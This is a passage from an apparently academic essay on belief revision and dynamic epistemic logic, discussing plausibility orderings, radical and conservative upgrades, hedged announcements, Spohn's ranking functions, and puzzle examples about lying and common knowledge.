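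If Alice believed that the door was closed, the three methods treat Bob's sentence the same way as "Your door was open, and you believe it was closed". State removal makes her beliefs inconsistent, and this is the only case in the table in which she believes his sentence. If she refuses contradictions, she rejects the sentence, so it stays true however often Bob repeats it. After a radical upgrade, the sentence is false in every state, so hearing it again changes nothing.

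### Beliefs about the moment before the message

Alice does not believe Bob's sentence after a radical upgrade, so Success fails. AGM avoids this problem by leaving out sentences about the agent's own beliefs. In logics that allow such sentences, van Benthem and Smets regard Success as the most controversial of the AGM postulates. Smets argues that Success would force a rational agent to acquire false beliefs.

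The failure looks less serious once we separate Alice's beliefs about how things were when Bob spoke from her beliefs about how things are now that she has heard him. Let m be Bob's sentence. The conditional belief B(m|m) is about the moment before the message. It holds because s2 is the most plausible state in which m is true, given the beliefs Alice has before she revises them. The formula [⇑m]Bm is about her beliefs after the upgrade. By the law for beliefs after a radical upgrade, it holds only if m is still true in s2 after she has upgraded. Since m is no longer true there, [⇑m]Bm is false. The upgrade doesn't change whether a fact such as "the door was open" is true, so for such a fact the two formulas agree whenever she has not already ruled it out.

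A version of Success that mentions the time still holds. Baltag and Smets (2011) observe in *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth* that an agent who takes in a true message comes to believe that it was true before the upgrade, because her most plausible states afterward are all states in which the message was true when she heard it. This seems to be all that anyone could want from Success, since Alice has learned everything Bob had to tell her and would be wrong to conclude that his sentence was still true.

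Van Ditmarsch judges lies similarly. If someone lies to a listener in Seville that it is raining there and that she doesn't know it, he counts the lie as successful when she believes that it is raining. He does not require her to believe the whole sentence, which she can't do consistently.

The distinction also affects the law that two successive announcements are equivalent to a single one. Suppose Bob announces "the door was open" and then "now you believe it". He cannot replace these with "the door was open and you believe it", because that is false before he speaks. If φ is the first announcement and ψ the second, the correct single announcement is φ ∧ [!φ]ψ, which means that φ is true and that ψ will be true once he has announced φ.

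### Conditionals about one's own beliefs

A similar confusion of times leads to a well-known difficulty for AGM. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that people decide whether to accept "if A, then B" by hypothetically adding A to what they know and considering B on that basis. Peter Gärdenfors turned this into a condition on revision, now called the Ramsey test, which says that "if A, then B" belongs to K exactly when B belongs to K∗A. He then proved that the test is essentially incompatible with the AGM postulates.

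Suppose Alice, Carol and Dan begin with no opinion about the office. Carol hears that the laptop is inside, Dan hears that the door was closed, and Alice hears both. None of this contradicts what they believed, so by Vacuity each adds what they heard. Alice's beliefs therefore include everything Carol and Dan believe.

The message "exactly one thing went wrong" is true in s2 and s3. It would lead Carol to believe that the state is s2, where the door was open, and Dan to believe that it is s3, where the door was closed. By the Ramsey test, Carol already believes "if exactly one thing went wrong, the door was open", and Dan already believes "if exactly one thing went wrong, the door was closed". Alice must then believe both conditionals, so on hearing the message she would have to believe that the door was both open and closed, which violates consistency.

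In a plausibility model, the conditional describes how Carol would respond to a message, which can change when she learns something, so it is a mistake to treat it as one more fact about the office. Suppose she ranks s1 and s2 together at the top, with s3 and s4 tied below them, and hears that the door was closed. After a radical upgrade her order is s1, s3, s2, s4, and learning that exactly one thing went wrong would now lead her to believe s3 instead of s2. Vacuity should not require her to keep the old conditional, just as it should not require someone who learns that the door was open to keep believing that she has no opinion about it.

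Van Benthem and Smets conclude that Ramsey's test is sound within limits. For plain facts φ and ψ, an agent believes ψ conditional on φ exactly when she would believe ψ after receiving φ as true information. Problems arise when the test is applied to beliefs about her own future beliefs, or to sets of beliefs that she has already revised.

### Anne's lie about Bill's number

Nearly every remark in a conversation changes what is true about the participants' beliefs. Van Ditmarsch illustrates this with the consecutive-numbers riddle, which J. E. Littlewood published in 1953. Someone whispers a natural number to Anne and another to Bill, and both know that the numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. A state is a pair of numbers with Anne's first, so the actual state is (2,3). Anne cannot tell it from (2,1), and Bill cannot tell it from (4,3).

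If both are honest, Anne first says that she doesn't know Bill's number. This removes (0,1), the only state in which she would know it, since no natural number is below 0. Bill then says that he doesn't know hers either. This removes (2,1), where he would know her number now that (0,1) is gone. Anne can then truthfully say that she knows his number, and this leaves only (2,3), so Bill knows hers too. Anne has said both "I do not know your number" and "I know your number", but she has not contradicted herself as Bob did about the door, because each sentence was true when she said it.

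Now suppose Anne opens with the lie "I know your number." Her statement would be true only in (0,1), and it is false in both states Bill considers possible, (2,3) and (4,3).

Credulous Bill accepts the claim and is left with no state he considers possible, so he believes everything, including that Anne has 2, that she has 4 and that she has 17. Van Ditmarsch ends the game here with Bill's protest, "That's a lie," but also considers treating the protest as a move in the game, by which Bill announces that his beliefs have become inconsistent. If Bill had 1, he would have believed Anne and concluded that she had 0, so from his protest she can infer that he has 3. She now knows his number, so her lie has become true.

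Skeptical Bill rejects the claim and still thinks that Anne has either 2 or 4, but his beliefs about her beliefs change. He now considers it possible that she thinks he believed her, which she could think only if she has 2 and is unsure whether he has 1 or 3. If she had 4, she would know that he has 3 or 5 and would recognize the lie either way. Van Ditmarsch remarks that this gives Bill some reason to think she has 2. That conclusion doesn't follow in the model, because the model doesn't represent why people lie.

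Revising Bill finds truthful speech more plausible than bluffing or lying. But in both (2,3) and (4,3) Anne is aware that she doesn't know his number, so lying is the only possible event. Both states are paired with that event and remain equally plausible. Like skeptical Bill, he concludes that she lied and that she has 2 or 4.

Van Ditmarsch calls this agreement a coincidence that arises because everything Bill believes at the start is knowledge. Bill has no states ranked as less plausible, so he has none to switch to if he revises his beliefs when Anne contradicts him. A plausibility ordering makes a difference only when an agent has beliefs that are not knowledge.

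Skeptical Bill and revising Bill can disagree after Anne's next remark. Suppose Bill has 1, and Anne, who has 2, tells the same lie. Both Bills now believe that she has 0, but skeptical Bill considers only (0,1) possible, while revising Bill ranks (0,1) first and (2,1) second. If Anne then confesses that she has 2, skeptical Bill does not believe her, while revising Bill comes to believe (2,1).

Van Ditmarsch also describes a lie that succeeds. Anne again has 2 and Bill has 3, and Anne first says truthfully that she doesn't know Bill's number. Bill then lies that he knows hers. Anne considers it possible that he has 1, so she believes him and says, "I know your number." She is sincere but mistaken. If she had 4, she would have recognized the lie, so Bill learns from her reply that she has 2, the number he had falsely claimed to know.

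### Repeating a true message

Smets asks why anyone would need to learn the same true sentence twice. If the sentence is about facts, hearing it again right after a radical upgrade changes nothing. But a sentence about the hearer's beliefs may be true in different states each time, because her beliefs have changed. Baltag and Smets studied what happens in the long run, for single agents in *Learning by questions and answers* (2009) and for groups in *Group belief dynamics under iterated revision* (2009). Their 2011 article restates the single-agent results for finite models.

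In one example, a pollster, Charles, wonders how Mary will vote. He finds it most plausible that she will vote Democrat (state d), then that she won't vote (n), and least plausible that she will vote Republican (r). An informant keeps telling him, "Either Mary will vote Republican, or you are wrong about whether she will vote Democrat." The sentence is true every time, because the actual state is r.

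| | Deletion | Conservative upgrade | Radical upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | d, n, r | d, n, r | d, n, r |
| After hearing it once | n, r | n, d, r | n, r, d |
| After hearing it twice | r | d, n, r | r, d, n |
| After hearing it three times | r | n, d, r | r, d, n |

At first Charles believes that Mary will vote Democrat, so the sentence is true in n and r. A conservative upgrade makes n the most plausible world. He now believes that she won't vote Democrat, so the sentence is true in d and r, and the next upgrade makes d the most plausible world again. This restores his original ranking, and the cycle repeats forever, although every message he hears is true. With either deletion or radical upgrade, r is his most plausible world by the second message.

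Radical upgrades can also cycle, but in a different way. Suppose the informant keeps repeating the sentence "Either Mary will vote Republican, or, if you learned that she won't, your belief about whether she will vote Democrat would be wrong." Whether this is true depends on what Charles believes conditional on her not voting Republican. Radical upgrades change his ranking from n, r, d to r, d, n, then to r, n, d, then back to r, d, n, and the last two rankings alternate forever. From the second ranking on, he correctly believes that she will vote Republican, and only his opinion about what she would do otherwise keeps changing.

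Baltag and Smets prove that this holds in general. In a finite model, an agent who makes radical upgrades with true messages eventually stops changing her plain beliefs, even if the messages differ and even if her conditional beliefs never settle. The proof can be put briefly:

1. Every message is true in the actual state. A state less plausible than the actual one therefore stays less plausible, whether the message is true in it or not.
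2. So the set of states at least as plausible as the actual one can only shrink, and in a finite model it shrinks only finitely often.
3. Once it has stopped, every message must be true in all of its states, since otherwise some of them would drop below the actual state.
4. The upgrades then leave the order within this set alone. Its top states are the most plausible overall, so her plain beliefs no longer change.

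Step 3 also implies that she eventually believes each message before she hears it. The argument fails for conservative upgrades. In Charles's case, these upgrades never move r, so n and d stay above it and keep changing places.

If the informant repeats a single sentence that involves no conditional beliefs, radical upgrades settle the whole ranking. Once the agent's plain beliefs stop changing, the set of states in which the sentence is true stops changing too, and one more upgrade fixes the order. Smets's slides extend this result to any sequence of such sentences, which is too strong. If Charles already ranks r first and alternately hears the true sentences "Republican or Democrat" and "Republican or not voting", d and n swap places every time. The 2011 article limits the result to repetitions of one sentence.

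Settled beliefs need not be true, because true messages may be too uninformative to correct an error. Baltag and Smets therefore consider an informant who always chooses a truth that the agent doesn't yet believe, and stops when none remains. With deletion or radical upgrades on a finite model, this informant must stop after finitely many messages. The agent then believes all and only the true sentences of the language, so no Moore sentence about her is true. If the informant only corrects false beliefs, the process also ends, and everything the agent believes is true, but she may have no opinion about some matters.

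Conservative upgrade offers no such guarantee. Baltag and Smets see a conflict between keeping as many of one's old beliefs as possible and getting closer to the truth. In Charles's case, any two successive messages contain enough information to identify the actual state, because r is the only state in which both are true. Yet after two conservative upgrades his ranking is the one he started with, so it retains no information from either message.

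## Changes of belief that plausibility orderings struggle to represent

So far, every message about the door has told Alice that it was open or that it was closed. Now suppose Bob is less sure and says only, "Your door might have been open." This gives Alice no reason to believe that it was open, but she trusts Bob enough to stop believing that it was closed, so she should suspend judgment. Belardinelli and Zhang call such a remark a hedged public announcement. In AGM terms, Alice should perform a contraction, since she gives up a belief about the office and gains none.

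Plausibility orderings can represent Alice's beliefs both before and after the remark. If we leave out the laptop, there are two states, c (closed) and o (open). She starts by ranking c above o and should end by ranking them equally. The event-priority rule compares events first and uses the old ranking of states only to break ties. Belardinelli and Zhang's Theorem 3.2 shows that, under this rule, no event model takes her from the first ranking to the second.

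The proof supposes that some event model does the job, so that Alice ends up with no opinion about the door:

1. She doesn't believe that the door was closed, so the updated model contains some pair (o, f), where f is an event. She doesn't believe that it was open either, so some pair (c, e) is at least as plausible as (o, f).
2. For the same reason, some pair (o, f′) is at least as plausible as (c, e).
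3. Alice originally found o less plausible than c. The old ranking therefore cannot have put (o, f′) level with (c, e) or above it, and f′ must be a more plausible event than e.
4. By step 1, e is at least as plausible as f. So f′ is more plausible than f, and (o, f′) is more plausible than (o, f).
5. The same argument applies to (o, f′) and yields a still more plausible pair, and so on without end. A plausibility model cannot contain such a series, so the event model does not exist.

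The rule makes two state-event pairs equally plausible only if their events are equally plausible and their states were equally plausible beforehand. An event can make o more plausible than c or leave it less plausible, but cannot make the two equally plausible. Adding conditional or safe beliefs to the language doesn't help, because Alice's plain beliefs already differ between the two rankings.

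### Adding states instead of reordering them

Belardinelli and Zhang's own solution goes back to models without a ranking, in which R(s) is the set of states an agent considers possible in s, and places no conditions on R(s). When the agents hear that φ might be false, an agent who believes φ in s adds to R(s) every state of the model in which φ is false. An agent who doesn't believe φ in s keeps R(s) as it was. If she had to add all those states, she would lose other beliefs merely because someone mentioned a possibility she had already allowed for.

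Writing [÷φ]ψ for "ψ is true after the hedged announcement that φ might be false", and ∀ψ for "ψ is true in every state of the model", the law for belief is

[÷φ]Bψ ↔ (B[÷φ]ψ ∧ (Bφ → ∀(¬φ → [÷φ]ψ))).

If ψ is a plain factual statement, the agent believes it after the change exactly when she believed it before and, if she also believed φ, ψ is true in every world where φ is false. As with public announcements, laws of this kind give a complete set of axioms.

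In the two-state example, Alice adds o to c and suspends judgment, as she should. The result is worse when we include the laptop. She considered only s1 possible, and the door is open in s2 and s4, so she now considers s1, s2 and s4 possible. The laptop is gone in s4, so Bob's remark about the door makes her stop believing that the laptop is inside.

Belardinelli and Zhang describe the same defect with a departmental meeting in place of the laptop. For Alice alone, we can easily fix it by reading Bob as saying that the door might have been open with the laptop inside, which adds only s2. But Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no choice of sentence works in general. In their example, Clark believes that Alice has true beliefs about the door and the meeting, but doesn't know what they are. If she believes the door was closed and there is a meeting, she should add the state where the door was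 open and there is a meeting. If she believes there is no meeting, she should add the state where the door was open and there is no meeting. Any single sentence that adds the right state in each case also adds the wrong one.

They suggest two remedies. One is to add only states that fit the agent's more entrenched beliefs, but then we need to know which beliefs those are, and a plausibility ordering is the usual way to represent this. The other is a more general kind of event model, which lists for each event the alternatives that an agent starts to consider because of it. These models can also represent private remarks, for example when Bob speaks to Alice while Clark is distracted and goes on believing that Alice thinks her door was closed. But whoever builds the event model has to pick out s2 rather than s4 by hand, even though Alice's ranking already put s2 above s4.

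The new operation keeps some of the AGM principles for contraction and loses others.

| Principle | What it requires when the agent hears that φ might be false | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | She believes what follows from her beliefs | Yes |
| Extensionality | Equivalent sentences have the same effect | Yes |
| Consistency | Consistent beliefs stay consistent | Yes |
| Success | She stops believing φ, unless φ is true in every state | For facts |
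| Inclusion | She gains no beliefs | For beliefs about facts |
| Vacuity | Nothing changes if she didn't believe φ | Only if no agent believes φ in any state |
| Recovery | Adding φ again restores what she had | Not in general |

Two further principles, about giving up conjunctions, also hold for facts.

Most of these failures are harmless. After Bob's remark, Alice believes that she has no opinion about the door. This new belief violates Inclusion, but an agent who is aware of her own beliefs could hardly avoid forming it. Success fails as it does for Moore sentences. If Bob says, "You might be wrong to believe that your door was closed," Alice suspends judgment, and then rightly believes that she has no false belief about the door.

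The loss of introspection is more serious. Suppose the door was closed in s1 and open in s2, and Alice has true beliefs about it in both states, so she considers only s1 possible in s1 and only s2 possible in s2. The actual state is s1, and Bob says that the door might have been open. Alice now considers both states possible in s1, but she still considers only s2 possible in s2, because there she never believed that the door was closed. So in s1 she has no opinion about the door, yet considers it possible that she believes it was open, and condition 5 fails. A radical upgrade never causes this loss. Belardinelli and Zhang call it undesirable and leave open which of their event models avoid it.

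### How far the theorem reaches

The ranking Alice should end up with, in which c and o are tied, is an ordinary plausibility model. The theorem therefore shows a limit of the event-priority rule, but it doesn't show that rankings cannot represent suspended judgment. Liberatore similarly found that radical upgrade cannot make unequal states equal.

Other rules for changing a ranking easily produce the tie. The Harper identity is AGM's long-standing recipe for contraction, and Huber sets it out alongside the Levi identity in *Ranking Theory*. To give up φ, the agent keeps only the beliefs she would also hold after revising by "not φ". Alice would move from s1 to s2 on hearing that the door was open, so to give up her belief that it was closed, she keeps what is true in both, including that the laptop is inside. Rodenhäuser's semi-trust leads to the same beliefs and also supplies a new ranking,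 with s1 and s2 tied at the top.

Even the event-priority rule can make Alice suspend judgment if her states contain more detail. Suppose they also specify whether Bob noticed anything odd about the door. She finds it most plausible that the door was closed and he noticed nothing. Next come two tied states in which he did notice something, one with the door closed and one with it open. Bob makes his hedged remark only if he noticed something, so when he speaks, she removes the top state and is left with the tie that was already in her ranking. She starts with the same plain beliefs about the door as in the two-state model, so the theorem depends on which model we begin with.

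This is a reasonable account of some hedged remarks, but it requires Alice to have judged in advance how much weight to give Bob's uncertainty. If she hasn't, she needs a rule that can make two states equally plausible.

### Ranks

Spohn's *Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988) gives each state a number, called its rank, with 0 for the most plausible. The distances between ranks matter, and some ranks may have no states, whereas Booth and Varzinczak's interval orders use numbers only to settle which states tie. In Spohn's theory, the rank of a sentence is the lowest rank among the states where it is true. An agent believes φ if "not φ" has a rank above 0, and that rank is the firmness of the belief.

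Spohn arrived at this by examining the two rules now known as radical and conservative upgrade. He objected that neither can be undone and that under both, the order of two unrelated messages affects the result. He also thought that radical upgrade treats every message as almost certain, while conservative upgrade lets the agent drop a message as soon as anything she believes along with it proves false. He concluded that no single degree of firmness suits every message, so each message must come with its own.

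To come to believe φ with firmness n, an agent moves the states where φ is true down together until the lowest has rank 0, and moves the states where φ is false together until the lowest has rank n. The differences in rank within each group stay the same. If n is 0, she ends up believing neither φ nor its negation.

Suppose Alice has her usual ordering, with ranks 0, 1, 2 and 2 for s1 to s4. The lowest rank among the open states, s2 and s4, is 1, so both move down by 1. The closed states, s1 and s3, move up by an amount that depends on the firmness.

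| Firmness of "open" | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | Belief about the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | no opinion |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | open |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | open |

The first row is the ordering Alice should have after Bob's hedged remark. She suspends judgment about the door but still believes that the laptop is inside, because both states where it is gone have ranks above 0. The second row, with s1 and s4 tied behind s2, is the only ordering that Darwiche and Pearl's postulates allow but none of the three main policies gave her. The third row is the ordering that a radical upgrade produces.

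Alice can also undo any of these changes. She originally believed with firmness 1 that the door was closed, and if she returns to that firmness from any row, she recovers exactly 0, 1, 2, 2. By contrast, when Bob corrected himself after a radical upgrade, s3 stayed above s2. An ordering doesn't keep the empty places between states, so it loses the information needed to put the states back where they were.

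### Evidence that adds up

Spohn's rule uses a number to set how firmly the agent believes the message afterward, whatever she believed before. Huber contrasts it with a variant, Shenoy conditionalization, in which the number measures the strength of the evidence and the result also depends on her initial beliefs.

The quantitative dynamic logic that Camargo studied in June 2026 has a rule of this second kind. The logic can express that an agent believes a sentence to degree x, meaning that the sentence is true in every state of rank x or lower. It has six revision rules, five of them due to van Ditmarsch, and one of the six represents mild evidence. The agent adds 1 to the rank of every state where the message is false and then, if no state still has rank 0, lowers all ranks equally until one does.

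If Alice hears mild evidence that the door was open, her ranks change to those in the first row of the table. A second such report changes them to those in the second row, and a third to those in the third row. So the first report makes her suspend judgment and the second convinces her. A single application of Camargo's rule, a numerical version of radical upgrade, takes her straight to the third row.

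Camargo argues that this last rule best captures the ideas behind AGM, partly because the rule for mild evidence violates Success. For hedged remarks that violation is an advantage, since Alice should not come to believe that the door was open. The mild-evidence rule may even handle such remarks better than Belardinelli and Zhang's operation or a shift to firmness 0, both of which always remove the contrary belief. Suppose Alice remembers turning the key and believes with firmness 3 that the door was closed. Bob's "might" should presumably make her a little less sure, and the mild-evidence rule lowers the firmness to 2.

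Adding strengths also removes the dependence on order that was a problem for the earlier theories. If Alice hears "open" and "closed" as equally strong evidence, the two reports cancel in either order and leave her ranks at 0, 1, 2, 2.

If event models use the same idea, Theorem 3.2 no longer applies to them. Let the rank of a pair be the rank of its state plus the rank of its event, so that events no longer have absolute priority over states. Suppose "Bob is right" has rank 0 and "Bob is wrong" has rank 1. Then s1 (rank 0, paired with "Bob is wrong") and s2 (rank 1, paired with "Bob is right") both end up with rank 1.

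### What the numbers measure

The ranks 0, 2, 4, 4 give the same ordering as 0, 1, 2, 2, but if Alice had the first set, one mild report would leave her believing that the door was closed. To use the theory we therefore need to know her ranks, which her ordering doesn't determine.

Huber offers a way to measure ranks. The rank of a sentence that an agent disbelieves is the number of sources it would take to make her stop disbelieving it, if she considered the sources independent and each just barely reliable. If Alice gives "the door was open" rank 2, for example, she needs two such sources. Huber adds that ranks have at best a ratio scale, like lengths, so only their proportions are meaningful. Doubling all the ranks changes nothing if we also double the strength of every message. Spohn develops a theory of measurement for ranks in *The Laws of Belief*.

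This gives the numbers a meaning, but it is doubtful that people's beliefs are so definite. Alice may have no settled view on whether it would take two strangers or three to persuade her that her laptop is gone. The test also relies on her judgment that the sources are independent, and Stalnaker's coins showed how much can depend on that. The theory also doesn't specify how strong Bob's "might" is. Spohn holds that rules of belief change describe how an agent should adjust the rest of her beliefs to an initial change, and that the way experience produces the initial change can't be rationally assessed. The event-priority rule had the same difficulty, because it took the agent's ranking of the events as given.

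The alternative also involves such choices. Huber reports an argument by Matthias Hild and Spohn that orderings are too coarse to represent every way in which one belief can depend on another, so a theory of repeated revision needs numbers. Semi-trust and an ordering are enough if Alice hears a hedged remark that should simply cancel her belief. She needs numbers when evidence should weaken a belief without destroying it, because an ordering cannot add up small amounts of evidence.

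### Agents who are wrong about their own beliefs

Numbers don't help with another kind of agent that Belardinelli and Zhang describe. An employer says he believes in gender equality but consistently favors one group in hiring. On one description, he believes that candidates from this group are better qualified and falsely believes that he doesn't believe it.

No plausibility model can represent an agent who is wrong about what he believes, because an agent who has the same ranking in every state is always right about his own beliefs. Camargo's logic has the same limitation, since an agent who believes something to degree x is certain that she does.

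A model without conditions on R(s) can represent the employer with two states. In the first, which is the actual state, the groups are equally qualified, and he considers only the second possible. In the second, one group is better, and he considers only the first possible, so he believes that the groups are equally qualified. In the actual state, he therefore believes that one group is better and also believes that he believes they are equally qualified.

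But describing how he should change is harder than representing him. If someone truthfully tells him, "You believe that one group is better qualified," public announcement logic leaves him believing everything, because the statement is false in the only state he considers possible. If he hears instead that he *might* believe it, Belardinelli and Zhang's rule adds every state in which he does, which here is just the actual state. He then considers both states possible and gives up the belief that one group is better. A tentative remark about his own mind removes his prejudice because, as in the laptop example, the rule adds states without regard to what else is true in them.

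The example can also be described in other ways. The employer may sincerely believe in equality and act from habit, or he may know what he believes and lie about it. If, like Levi, we read the model as describing commitments, mistakes about oneself are failures to live up to those commitments, not counterexamples to the model. I would not count this limit heavily against plausibility orderings in particular, since it comes from the assumption of introspection, which is part of KD45 with or without a ranking. One could also keep the orderings and drop the assumption by letting the agent's ranking vary from state to state, though the laws for upgrades would then need revising.

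### Suppositions that the agent knows to be false

Alice knows that her office is on the ground floor, but she can still wonder whether a thief could have climbed through the window if the office had been on the third floor. Her plausibility model contains no third-floor states, so in the model, on this supposition, she believes both that a thief could have got in and that no thief could.

Spohn avoids the problem by giving a finite rank to every sentence that is true in some state, because his rules could never revise a belief held with maximal firmness. Alice could give the third-floor states a very high rank and reason about them as about any others. But she would then know very little in the sense used here, since only what is true in every state would count as knowledge. Theories that allow infinite ranks need a convention for what the agent believes on an infinitely implausible supposition.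 Huber lists two proposals. On one she believes everything, and on the other she believes only logical truths.

*Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, late 2025) keeps knowledge and adds a new component. It starts from an example by Harvey Lederman. Two players on a game show, Roman and Columba, see a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. If both press a button and the mast is taller than 100 cm, each wins $1,000. It seems to be public between them that the mast is taller than 100 cm. But each can judge its height only to within about 10 cm. For all Roman knows, the mast is 290 cm tall, in which case, for all Columba knows, it is 280 cm tall, and repeating this step eventually reaches heights below 100 cm. So they lack common knowledge, in the usual sense, that the mast is taller than 100 cm, which would require that both know it, both know that both know it, and so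 on.

Bozdag and Roy reply that a player can consider a height possible and still have good reason to believe that it is wrong. In their model 300 cm is the most plausible height for both players, so each has reason to believe it, reason to believe that the other has reason to believe it, and so on. They also want to say that the players' eyesight would have been just as reliable with another boat, so if the mast had been 200 cm tall, both would have had reason to believe that it was. But Roman knows that it isn't 200 cm tall, so the ordinary definition gives an empty answer.

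Bozdag and Roy fill the gap with a selection function, a device from the study of counterfactuals. The function takes a supposition and a state and picks out a state where the supposition is true. The agent's conditional beliefs then depend on her ranking at that state. Bozdag and Roy build a separate model for each possible height, centered on a state where the mast has that height and both players find it most plausible. On the supposition that the mast is 200 cm tall, the function selects the center of the 200 cm model, and Roman believes that the mast is 200 cm tall and that Columba believes so too. For Alice, the function would select a state where her office is on the third floor, and her ranking there would determine what she thinks about the thief.

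Bozdag and Roy offer the construction only for this case, and they allow only basic facts as suppositions. It also serves a different purpose from the conditional beliefs in earlier sections, which described how Alice would revise her beliefs if she learned φ. She will never learn from a true report that her office is on the third floor, so a theory of revision doesn't need to cover that case. Plausibility orderings fall short only if we also want them to cover counterfactual reasoning. The selection function then has to come from somewhere else, because a ranking of the ground-floor states doesn't determine which third-floor state Alice should imagine.
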